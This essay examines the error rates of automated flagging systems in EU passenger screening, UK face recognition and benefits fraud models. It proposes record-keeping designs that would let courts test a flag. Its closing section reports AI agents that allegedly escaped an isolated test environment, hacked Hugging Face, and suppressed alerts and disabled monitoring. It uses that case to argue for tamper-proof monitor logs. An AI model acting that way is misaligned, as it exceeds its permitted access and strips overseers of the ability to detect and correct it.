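EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national unit, whose software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with set criteria for suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice addressed its accuracy in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Staff who reviewed the software's matches from 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were incorrect.

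A letter from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, gives the Commission's figures for 2019. The software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and staff sent details of 0.11% to the police or other authorities. Out of every 100,000 passengers, the software flagged 590 and staff dropped about 480 of them. Since nearly all passengers are innocent, the false positive rate was only about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in the benefits example. Yet about four-fifths of the flags were wrong, because so few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals. Some of the 110 passed on may also have been innocent.

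Germany's results were much worse. According to *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021), the software produced 111,588 matches in 2019, of which only 1,960 (less than 2%) remained after officials checked them. Many people have similar names, and booking data often lack a date of birth.

The CJEU accepted that so many errors made the system less suitable for its purpose, but didn't strike it down. The screening had identified some dangerous passengers, and staff had to check every match. The court wrote that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on that check working properly, and it set conditions. Each unit must have clear criteria for reviewing matches and keep records of both the screening and the review. Its screening criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence, and it must revise them regularly to reduce wrong matches.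 It may pass on a match only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. The authorities that receive the match may not act against a passenger on the software's result alone, and if the reviewer disagreed with the software, they must give priority to the reviewer's conclusion.

The ruling also bars machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. The judges reasoned that if nobody could discover why a program had produced a match, staff couldn't review it properly and the passenger couldn't challenge it. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and the passenger must be able to as well unless state security is at stake.

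Thönnes and Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), object that the court in that case never said how many wrong matches would be too many. The judgment doesn't discuss the base rate problem, although it was raised at the hearing. Thönnes and Vavoula also doubt that officials who face thousands of matches can review each one properly, and warn that reviewers may more readily accept matches that fit their prejudices.

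The ruling is still defensible for a system where a match first leads an official to look at an innocent passenger's booking. It would be a poor precedent for treating a match as proof. It also relies heavily on reviewers whose error rate nobody seems to have measured, and the five-in-six figure assumes that they were right.

### The duty to check for bias

South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, challenged the use of this system on two days, one in December 2017 and one in March 2018. The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies could affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty. Law Gazette reported that the breach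 covered both days and was continuing.

The lower court had thought there was "an air of unreality" about this complaint because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed and called it a serious issue that the police should have considered properly.

A witness for NEC, the manufacturer, said the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide mix of ethnic groups. In evidence quoted by the Court of Appeal, Bridges's expert, Dr Jain, acknowledged that he couldn't say whether the system discriminated. NEC would not disclose the training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that the police could not delegate their own legal duty to the company. They were right not to treat NEC's assurance as enough, because a balanced training set doesn't guarantee equal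 error rates.

The police had results for 290 alerts, 188 for men and 102 for women. The alerts were wrong for 124 of the men, or 66%, and for 84 of the women, or 82%. A police witness said that many of the wrong alerts for women came from two people on the watch list with unusually generic features.

These figures don't reveal the false positive rate for either sex, because the system immediately deleted the faces it didn't match. If equal numbers of innocent men and women walked past, the system wrongly flagged men more often, even though an alert for a woman was more likely to be wrong. The judges noted that nobody could check for bias without knowing the race and sex of everyone the cameras had scanned.

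The police also argued that an officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. The judges did not accept this, partly because people misidentify faces too. Two years later, the EU court tolerated wrong passenger matches mainly because of a human check. The two rulings are compatible because the British judges were asking whether the police had investigated possible bias, which an officer can't do by checking one match at a time.

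The court did not find that the software was biased, and it set no limit on how far error rates may differ. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, points out that the duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, not the outcome. The case matters in practice because of who has to test the software, and Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) discuss it as an answer to that question in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*. Bridges could not have tested the software himself, and he won without proving bias because the police had never checked for it.

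### Accuracy figures for British benefits

DWP, the British benefits department, has used an automated system to pick housing benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the claims it marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were investigated unnecessarily, according to a Guardian report summarised by AMLP Forum, a website about financial crime. A precision of one-third is respectable for an investigative lead, and much higher than that of the EU's passenger screening. But the system was looking for both fraud and honest mistakes, so an even smaller share of the flagged claimants had been dishonest.

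In an assessment published in July 2025, DWP said its model for screening requests for Universal Credit advances was 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests in 2024–25. The assessment gives neither the model's precision nor the base rate of fraud.

The department says it built this sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It presumably took the same fraction of each group, or adjusted the results, so that the sample represented all requests. In that case, 2.9 is the precision divided by the base rate. The sample can't have been half high-risk and half low-risk, because the figure could then be at most 2. For example, if 20% of flagged requests and none of the others were fraudulent, a half-and-half sample would contain 10% fraud.

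Without the base rate, that ratio is compatible with almost any precision. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, about 3% of the flags are right, and if 10% are, 29% are right. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's top civil servant, told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. It estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60m of the £0.8bn in advances in 2024–25. Even if the top of that range, 7.5%, were also the share of requests that were wrong, about 22% of the flags would be right. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate measures money rather than requests, includes honest mistakes, and covers what remained after the department's checks.

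The ratio also implies that a flag is fairly weak evidence. Where fraud is rare, a flag that raises its probability 2.9 times has a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 18 in the worked example. Dividing the roughly 7,000 flagged requests that officials rejected by the total number of flags would give the model's precision, but DWP withholds how often it uses the model.

The 2025 assessment is more informative about differences between groups. The table shows, for each group, how likely the model was to flag a request and how likely a flag was to be correct, both as multiples of the comparison group's figures. A flag counts as correct if an official refused the payment.

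| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 made up only 0.1% of the requests, though the figure for them looks shocking. The result for couples deserves more attention than it has had. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single people but was right about them less than a quarter as often, so if 20% of the flags on single claimants were correct, fewer than 5% of those on couples were. The department still classed this as a "good" outcome because both of the couples' figures were below one, a test too weak to catch this difference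 in accuracy.

A model can be equally precise for two groups and still treat them unequally. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as flags on UK nationals. But the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to face a check. An earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said in 2025 that it would retrain the model to reduce the differences for age and nationality.

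The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action. Classified information from the department had satisfied it that the model doesn't use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. This is some reassurance about how the department built the model, but it doesn't explain the 2.27 figure, because other facts about a claim can be more common among foreigners and have the same effect as using nationality.

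Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department measured, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others, such as race and sex. Civil Service World reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". After *Bridges*, a public body would be unwise to treat missing data as a reason not to investigate further. The department has done more than South Wales Police did, but it could also ask a sample of flagged claimants the missing questions. No court has yet decided whether its checks are enough.

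A claimant who disputes a flag today would need results for the retrained model, not those from 2024–25. DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

### Common faults in reported error rates

Companies and agencies often quote a rate from a laboratory or a pilot as if it applied to real cases. DWP's pilot of the housing benefit system found errors in nearly two-thirds of flagged claims, about twice the share that reviewers found once the system was in regular use. Face recognition software that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a still from a street camera. The Home Office's expert in the English-test cases relied on a trial involving a different exam.

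Another mistake is checking only the flagged cases. Suppose an agency knows that 900 of its 5,850 flags were right, but has never checked the other 94,150 claims. If there were 1,000 frauds in all, the system caught 90% of them and the likelihood ratio is 18. If there were 9,000, it caught only 10% and the likelihood ratio is less than 2. The precision is 15% either way, but in the second case 9% of all claims are fraudulent, so a flag adds little evidence of fraud. This is why DWP's random checks on low-risk requests are good practice.

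An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. A false positive rate of 5% could be 4% for nine-tenths of claimants and 14% for the rest. If 1% of each group commits fraud and the system flags 90% of those who do, about 19% of the flags would be right in the larger group and 6% in the smaller one. A tribunal that relied on the average would overestimate the strength of the evidence against anyone in the smaller group.

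Finally, people multiply the probabilities of features that aren't independent. In *People v. Collins* (1968), witnesses to a Los Angeles robbery had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor guessed how common each feature was, multiplied the guesses and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would fit. California's Supreme Court overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for the guesses, and many men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying the two probabilities made the combination seem rarer than it was. Even a correct figure would have been the chance that a random couple fitted the description, which is different from the chance that this couple was innocent.

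The same mistake can happen with the patterns that American officials use as evidence against food stores. Suppose large sales, rapid sales and emptied accounts are each ten times as common in stores that buy benefits for cash as in other stores. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000. But a large family that does its monthly shopping in two quick transactions could produce all three patterns in one visit, so the correct combined ratio might be little more than ten. The judges in those cases didn't multiply ratios, but a long list of overlapping patterns can also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

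### Whether the law should set a limit

No general legal rule limits how often a flag may be wrong. American judges consider error rates under *Daubert*, which sets no maximum, and neither *Ligue des droits humains* nor *Bridges* sets one. The EU's AI Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems but does not give a number. After a Michigan system's automatic fraud findings proved mostly wrong, the state legislature required other evidence but did not set an acceptable error rate.

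A legal ceiling on error rates would help people who can't afford an expert, because they could compare the agency's published figure with the limit. It would also force agencies to measure their errors, and a ratio like DWP's 2.9 would no longer be enough. Rulings on the same system would be more consistent. Judges see one case at a time, so an error rate that seems tolerable in a single hearing may affect thousands of people who never get a hearing. Regulators already set tolerances for simpler instruments, such as the devices police use to measure speed.

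The main objection is that no single number would work. A maximum false positive rate of 1% would allow the EU's passenger screening, where most flags are wrong, but forbid the system in the last row of the first table, where 95% of flags are right. A minimum precision could make a system unlawful because it had deterred fraud, since its precision would fall with the base rate. An agency could also raise its precision by flagging only the most obvious cases or by defining errors narrowly.

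The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after the flag. Gunshot alerts may justify sending a patrol car even if they are usually wrong. If courts set a fixed limit, judges might stop questioning any system that met it, even if it worked badly for people like the claimant in front of them.

These objections are convincing against a single limit for every flag, but much weaker against a rule for cases where the flag is the only evidence. Under such a rule, the agency could have to show that flags of that kind, in a population like the accused person's, are right often enough to meet the standard of proof. In a civil case, that means more than half the time. Courts would not need new legislation for this, because it only puts numbers on a burden of proof the agency already carries in most cases. DWP could not have met this requirement with the figures it published for the advances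 model in 2025.

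## Designing a flagging tool whose output can be tested in court

An agency can't prove how often its flags are right unless it has kept the evidence, and many of the agencies and companies in these cases hadn't. Cybercheck's software discarded the data behind its reports, and a USDA analyst didn't know who had set his own program's thresholds. The rulings show fairly clearly what a judge or an accused person will ask about a flag, although no court has written a specification for a flagging tool. A developer can make the tool store the answers when it raises the flag, before the information is lost.

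### The record behind one flag

In this invented example, Nadia Cole, a tenant who claimed as a single adult, gets a rent allowance of £930 a month from an agency. In March 2026 the agency's model flags her claim because her former partner, Peter Lane, may be living with her, which would end her entitlement. The agency suspends her payments, then ends her award and demands back the £1,860 it paid for January and February. She appeals. The record of her flag follows.

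| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | Claim 20418: possible undeclared partner. 3 March 2026, 02:14 |
| Inputs | Claim form, 6 January 2026: one adult. Credit file, received 2 March 2026: a car-finance application of 11 November 2024 links Peter Lane to the address. Electricity, supplier's estimate for February 2026: 40% above the average for one adult |
| Software | Model 4.2, in use since 12 January 2026 |
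| Threshold | 0.70. R. Shaw, head of fraud, chose it on 9 January 2026 to produce about 400 reviews a month |
| Score | 0.74. In the latest outside test, 31% of flags scoring 0.70 to 0.80 were correct |
| Reasons | Without the credit link, the score would be 0.41. Without the electricity estimate, it would be 0.66 |
| Alternatives considered | Different flat in the same building: no, the flat number matches. Former partner who has moved out: not checked |
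| First finding, score hidden | M. Ortiz, 5 March, 10:02 to 10:31: "Can't tell. Credit link is old. Ask for tenancy agreement and Lane's current address." |
| Second finding, score shown | M. Ortiz, 5 March, 10:33: "Partner likely. Suspend." |
| Later corrections | 19 May 2026, known error 31: model 4.2 treats address links over a year old as current. Model 4.3 gives a score of 0.41 |
| Fingerprint | Hash of all entries up to 5 March, sent to the audit office that evening. Separate hash for the correction |

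Each input has a source and, where it matters, both the date the agency received it and the date of the fact it reports. The credit file reached the agency the day before the flag, but the fact in it was almost 16 months old. A record with only the date of receipt would make old information look recent. The record also marks which inputs are reported facts and which are estimates, because Michigan's software treated estimated weekly wages as real ones.

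The version number matters because two versions of one DNA program, given the same evidence, produced likelihood ratios that differed by a factor of more than a billion. The agency also has to keep the old version working, or nobody can rerun Cole's case on it.

Shaw chose the 0.70 threshold to suit the number of cases her staff could review. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to look at, but it has no bearing on whether Cole broke the rules. If the record left out her reason, a tribunal might assume that fraud becomes likely at 0.70. The score of 0.74 could also be misread as a 74% probability, so the record puts the test result beside it.

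The reasons show how different data would have changed the outcome, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian credit case. Cole can see that the flag needed both the credit link and the electricity estimate, and that she only has to disprove one of them.

For a face search, the alternatives are the other people on the candidate list. They matter because Robert Williams was only ninth on his list. For a fraud model, the alternatives are the innocent explanations and what staff did about them. "Not checked" is awkward for an official to write, but it is the most useful entry in Cole's record, so the form has to allow it. Michigan's questionnaire had no option for claimants who met the conditions.

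Ortiz made one finding before seeing the score and another after, because reviewers tend to accept a machine's output. Britain's benefits department never shows its reviewers the score. Showing it to Ortiz after she has written down her own view protects the first finding just as well, and it reveals whether the score changed her mind. The agency could go further and let the first finding stand unless she cites new evidence. The record includes times because similar entries in Michigan's audit trail contradicted a state witness.

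The tool records each correction as a new entry and keeps all earlier ones. When a ShotSpotter employee changed a sound's label from firework to gunfire, the original label became important to the defence.

The last field is a hash, a short code calculated from the rest of the record, like those Google uses to recognise copies of an image. Changing a single character of the record produces a completely different hash. The agency sends the hash to an outside body, because anyone who can edit the record could also replace a hash stored beside it. The outside body can't read the record from the hash but can later confirm that nobody has altered it. The English-test recordings had lost even their original time and place stamps.

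A matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since the hash was computed. If the credit agency had linked the wrong man to Cole's flat, the hash would still match the incorrect record.

### How each side would use the record

Suppose the hearing takes place in September 2026, and the agency must justify withdrawing an award. Its representative starts with the parts of the record that help its case. The flat number matches, so the credit file does concern Cole's home. A reviewer spent half an hour on the case before she saw the score. The audit office confirms that nobody has edited her findings.

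The agency also has new evidence. In April it wrote to Lane's employer, whose payroll file listed Cole's address as Lane's home in February 2026. The list of inputs shows that the model never had this information, so the agency can present it as separate evidence. Without the list, the tribunal couldn't tell whether the payroll entry and the flag were two pieces of evidence or one piece counted twice.

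Cole's representative has more evidence to use. The flag depended on a link that was almost 16 months old, and the corrected model wouldn't have flagged her. Even before the correction, fewer than a third of flags with similar scores had been right. Ortiz couldn't tell whether Lane lived there before she saw the score, and she changed her mind within two minutes of seeing it. She had suggested asking for two documents, but nobody asked for either.

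The agency's best response is to stop relying on the flag. The agency may have been wrong to suspend Cole in March, but the tribunal has to decide whether Lane lived with her in January and February, and the payroll file is some evidence that he did. Cole answers that Lane moved out in early 2025 and never updated his employer, and she produces his tenancy agreement for another flat. The tribunal can settle that dispute without understanding the model. If the agency had disclosed only the score and a note that staff had reviewed the case, the tribunal might have taken the payroll entry as confirmation that the system was reliable.

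### Evidence about the whole system

The record of one flag can't show how often such flags are right. The 31% in Cole's record comes from an outside test, so she should also be able to find out who ran that test and which cases it used.

Outsiders should run the test, to avoid the problem with TrueAllele, whose developer had written or co-written most of the peer-reviewed studies of it. A developer can supply the software and pay for the test, but shouldn't choose the cases or decide whether to publish the results. The cases should resemble the ones that will come to court, unlike the trial the Home Office used to defend its voice matches, which was on a different exam. For Cole's agency, that means including tenants who have lodgers, have recently separated or have out-of-date credit files. A test with a few dozen honest people whose partners had left over a year earlier would probably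 have exposed error 31 before it affected Cole.

The testers also need correct answers to compare the model's flags against, so they shouldn't do what the assessment of Britain's advances model did and rely on the agency's past decisions. They could collect new documents for a sample of claims and decide each one without knowing whether the model had flagged it.

The agency should also check some unflagged claims at random. South Wales Police could not compare false positive rates for men and women, because its system deleted the faces it didn't match. If Cole's agency reviews 400 flagged claims a month, it could mix in 100 unflagged ones without telling reviewers which are which. This would show what the model misses and stop reviewers from assuming that every file is suspicious. The agency can also add old cases with known answers and misleading scores, to measure how often reviewers reverse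 a correct first finding. The Amsterdam judges who ruled against Uber wanted evidence that human review was more than a formality, and this measurement would provide it.

A known-error log lists the faults that developers find in a tool. Fujitsu's engineers knew of bugs in Horizon that the accused branch managers didn't know about. Each entry should give the date somebody reported the fault, the versions affected, the repair and the past flags the fault may have changed. Error 31, for example, concerns everyone whom model 4.2 flagged because of an old address link, and most of them will never have appealed. The agency can use the log to find and notify them.

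The agency should keep all this until the last appeal ends or the time for appealing runs out. A fixed period is simpler to administer but can end before the case does. ETS told Abhishek Korgaonkar that it couldn't supply test recordings after more than two years, and his case lasted far longer. If a claimant never received the decision, the time for appealing should start when she finds out about it. The system also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion once somebody threatens to sue.

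The agency can assemble most of its disclosure before it flags anyone. The package would contain a plain description of the system, its version history, test reports, threshold decisions, the error log, the instructions to reviewers, and a draft protective order for the code and weights. New Jersey's Supreme Court now treats several of these items as the minimum disclosure for a facial recognition search. The academics at Probable Futures would also disclose any remote access or manual changes, which the Post Office concealed for years. Cole would receive her own record with the decision and could ask for the rest. If the agency can send the package the same day, it can hardly argue that disclosure is too burdensome.

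### Certifying electronic records in American courts

Parties in American federal courts used to call a witness to show that an electronic record was authentic, often at some expense and when nobody disputed the point. The 2017 amendments to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* allowed a written certificate instead, and the drafters' note cites the expense and inconvenience of calling a witness as the reason.

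Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system. A qualified person certifies that the process "produces an accurate result", and the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives app data and a security system's entry and exit records as examples. Proskauer cites an example from the rule's drafters, a computer's automatic log of the USB devices connected to it. According to *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, the rule combines Rule 901(b)(9) with the rules that let a company certify its business records.

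Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The person who certifies the copy must have authenticated it by "a process of digital identification", as JD Supra quotes the rule. This usually means checking that the copy and the original have the same hash.

In federal court, Cole's agency could have an engineer certify under Rule 902(13) that the system calculated a score of 0.74 at 02:14 on 3 March and stored it. If the agency copied its logs for Cole's expert, an analyst could certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy was exact.

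Neither certificate would be evidence that Lane lived in the flat, although the phrase "accurate result" might suggest otherwise. A careful certificate would state only that the system records its calculations accurately, and other evidence would have to address the quality of those calculations. Cole's lawyer should read the wording closely, since a judge could take a vague certificate as an assurance that the model is reliable. Whatever the wording, she could still object that the score was unreliable or irrelevant.

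### Logging, oversight and explanation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires some of these practices for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems, including software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the current dates for Annex III systems.

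| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The system's provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Whoever uses the system must assign competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months and tell people about its use | 2 December 2027 |
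| 86 | Whoever uses the system must explain its role in a decision | 2 August 2026, with some doubt about its effect before December 2027 |

The logging rule leaves much of the detail to the developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The only detailed list is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the threshold, the score or the other candidates. It also requires the input only when a search produced a match, so a system could comply without storing the image from a failed search, even though a defence lawyer may want that image.

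Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a disputed flag. Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund about six months after it accused him, so an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted his before he had grounds to sue. An agency could reasonably read "appropriate" to mean until appeals end, but it may not keep logs that long unless it is required to.

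The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities, whose mistakes can put people in jail.

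The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use these systems to give their overseers training and the authority to act. Police who search recorded footage for a face must document each use in the case file, and may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the search result alone. The file entry would help a defendant who might otherwise never hear of the search. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. An agency needs a named reviewer, a defined power to intervene and a record of what happened. Cole's record names the reviewer and covers most of what happened, but doesn't show whether Ortiz could have closed the case on her own authority.

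The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used in Austria, this one doesn't require a solely automated decision, so it could help people whose cases a human reviewed. But other laws can restrict it, and it applies only where those laws don't already provide the same right.

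The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains it, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that provisions without a special date apply from that day. However, the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A claimant can ask for an explanation now, but an agency can argue that the right doesn't yet cover its system.

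The high-risk rules cover a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If Cole lived in the EU, her agency might not have to keep logs under the Act until more than four years after it flagged her. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data, but a claimant can't use that power herself.

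### Three tiers of scrutiny

Britain has no such rules for evidence from software, only the presumption that computers work. Probable Futures proposed replacing that presumption with three tiers. A system's tier would depend on how complex it is, how much human interpretation its output needs, and whether an independent regulator backs it.

The top tier is for complex systems that output probabilities, such as face recognition and risk scoring. Prosecutors would have to disclose the sources of the training data, error rates for different demographic groups and peer-reviewed validation studies. They would also need independent accreditation and testimony from data scientists. Cole's model would belong in this tier if a prosecutor used it.

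Semi-automated tools, such as software that flags drivers who seem to be holding a phone, form the middle tier. Courts would presume such a tool reliable once prosecutors showed that its operators had followed the manufacturer's procedures, and the accused could use other data to rebut that presumption. In 2020, Peter Marrable similarly used GPS data to contest a speed camera reading of 72 mph in a temporary 50 mph zone.

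The bottom tier covers regulated devices that apply fixed rules, such as breathalysers. A calibration certificate would normally be enough, but the defence could demand maintenance records or arrange its own test.

To keep costs down, the proposal would exempt ordinary emails and video recordings, and would accept a short certificate for a reliable system unless the defence raised a specific problem. A judge could hold a hearing on reliability before the trial. The submission also argues that if the state won't fund a defence expert, it shouldn't rely on the digital evidence.

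Matching scrutiny to the technology is better than presuming that everything works, but the tiers don't fit some of the worst failures. Robodebt did simple arithmetic by a fixed rule, which suggests the bottom tier, but it had no regulator or calibration, so it doesn't really fit there. DNA mixture analysis is in the middle tier, so courts would presume it reliable, even though programs can disagree as widely as they did about the gun in Anderson's case. The submission recommends judgment case by case, especially in the middle tier. A developer would be wiser to plan for the harm a wrong flag can do than for the software's likely tier, because a simple rule that can stop someone's income needs as full a record as a neural network that can do the same.

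The submission also counts automatic logs as software-generated evidence, so the record of Cole's flag would itself need some proof of reliability. The hash and the certificate could also serve as that proof.

### Monitors that watch AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Companies that run them use monitoring tools, often AI models themselves, to flag agents that seem to be doing something they shouldn't. Until recently these flags mattered mostly to the company's own engineers, but the events of July 2026 gave public authorities a reason to want them.

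OpenAI announced that month that its AI had left a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed isolation controls and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

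In a letter on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. The list covers everything connected with the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, earlier intrusions, and the oversight of its tests, though it doesn't mention monitoring logs by name. The letter warned of sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying or failing to keep evidence that a court may need. Alabama followed with a subpoena later in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A company that routinely deletes its logs after a few weeks has to be able to stop deleting them as soon as it receives such a letter.

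The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

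No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Monitoring logs could help decide whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. Suppose an invented company's monitor flags an agent at 01:12 for contacting an outside server. An engineer opens the alert at 09:40 and stops the agent at 09:55. The state would point out that nobody opened the alert for more than eight hours. The company would reply that its engineer acted within 15 minutes of seeing it, and could show that most such alerts had been harmless. The server's owner would want to know what the agent did between 01:12 and 09:55.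 If the log contained only the time of the alert, none of them could use it to establish these facts.

An agent's record therefore needs some fields that Cole's doesn't, including the instructions the agent received, who gave them, and what the agent had permission to do. It should keep the agent's commands separate from the labels the monitor assigns to them. An engineer could readily certify a list of commands under Rule 902(13), but the label "malicious" is a judgement that would need validation like any other flag, and would fall into the top tier of the British proposal. If the agent explains its behaviour, the record should present the explanation as the agent's account, not as a finding.

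The log also has to show when the monitor was running, because a lack of alerts tells a court nothing if the monitor was off. Boone reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Logs should therefore go to storage that the agents have no permission to change, with the hashes kept in a separate location. This also helps an accused company, which otherwise can't rule out that an agent altered the log.

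Companies also need a fixed definition of an incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. The state presents the gap as part of a pattern of secrecy, but there may be an innocent explanation, such as different criteria for the two counts. If a company writes down its definition in advance and keeps a numbered list of incidents, an outsider can check which explanation is right.

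### What good records cost

Detailed logs hold information about people who have done nothing wrong. Peter Lane never applied for a rent allowance, but his address history is in Cole's record. An agent's log may contain customers' documents and employees' messages. The agency can remove most of this privacy risk by quickly deleting data on unflagged people, except those in the random sample. It can also log who opens each record.

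Testing for bias creates a harder privacy problem, because an agency can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. Under the European Union's Omnibus, organisations that use AI systems, and not only the developers of high-risk ones, may now process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

The expense is mostly staff time. Cole's agency spends 200 hours a month reviewing 400 flagged claims at half an hour each, and reviewing 100 random claims would add 50 hours. The outside tests and the upkeep of old versions cost extra. A small charity or town council may find this too much, and might do better with a simple published rule that claimants can check themselves. For a national agency, the cost looks modest compared with the $20 million that Michigan paid to settle its claimants' lawsuit, or the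 larger cost of Robodebt.

Good records would also help fraudsters, because they put the indicators, the weights and the cases the system missed in one place. The protective order in the disclosure package deals with most of that risk, and a court's expert could examine the logs of AI monitors under similar terms.

The hardest problem with a known-error log is legal liability, because the log is a dated list of the owner's mistakes in the owner's own words. Any competent lawyer for Cole would ask for it first. California's complaint already uses what OpenAI told investigators and the public, so another company's lawyers might conclude that the company should investigate and write down less. In American law, Rule 407 generally stops a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, but it often doesn't cover the report that identified the fault.

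Keeping poor records is risky as well. The same complaint objects that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can penalise a party that destroys evidence, and an agency with the burden of proof may lose if it has no records. These risks will probably persuade a large company that expects to be in court to keep good records. They are less likely to persuade an agency whose claimants rarely appeal, so the law has to require that agency to keep them. Legislators could also limit the use of a promptly reported error in claims for damages, provided that everyone it affected still received the report and could use it to challenge their own flag.
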